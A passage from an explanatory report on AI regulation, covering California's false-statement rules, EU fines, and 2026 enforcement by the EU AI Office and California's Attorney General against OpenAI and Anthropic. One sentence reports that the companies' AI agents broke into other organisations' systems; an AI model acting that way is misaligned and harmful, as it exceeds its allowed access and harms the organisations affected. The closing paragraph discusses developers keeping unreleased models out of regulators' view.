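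California's law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but it doesn't expressly prohibit false statements about compute. The maximum EU fine for a group with $2 billion in annual revenue would be about $60 million, so a developer active in both places has much more reason to keep careful compute records for the European Commission than for California.

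### Enforcement so far

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. She said the requests addressed issues such as security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

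Formal proceedings could begin in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

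None of these actions is known to concern how a developer counted its compute. The European cases could still affect split training. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers the incidents. A developer would use the same argument to keep its unreleased teacher model outside the Act. If the Commission defeats that argument, companies will find it harder to keep regulators from seeing such models.
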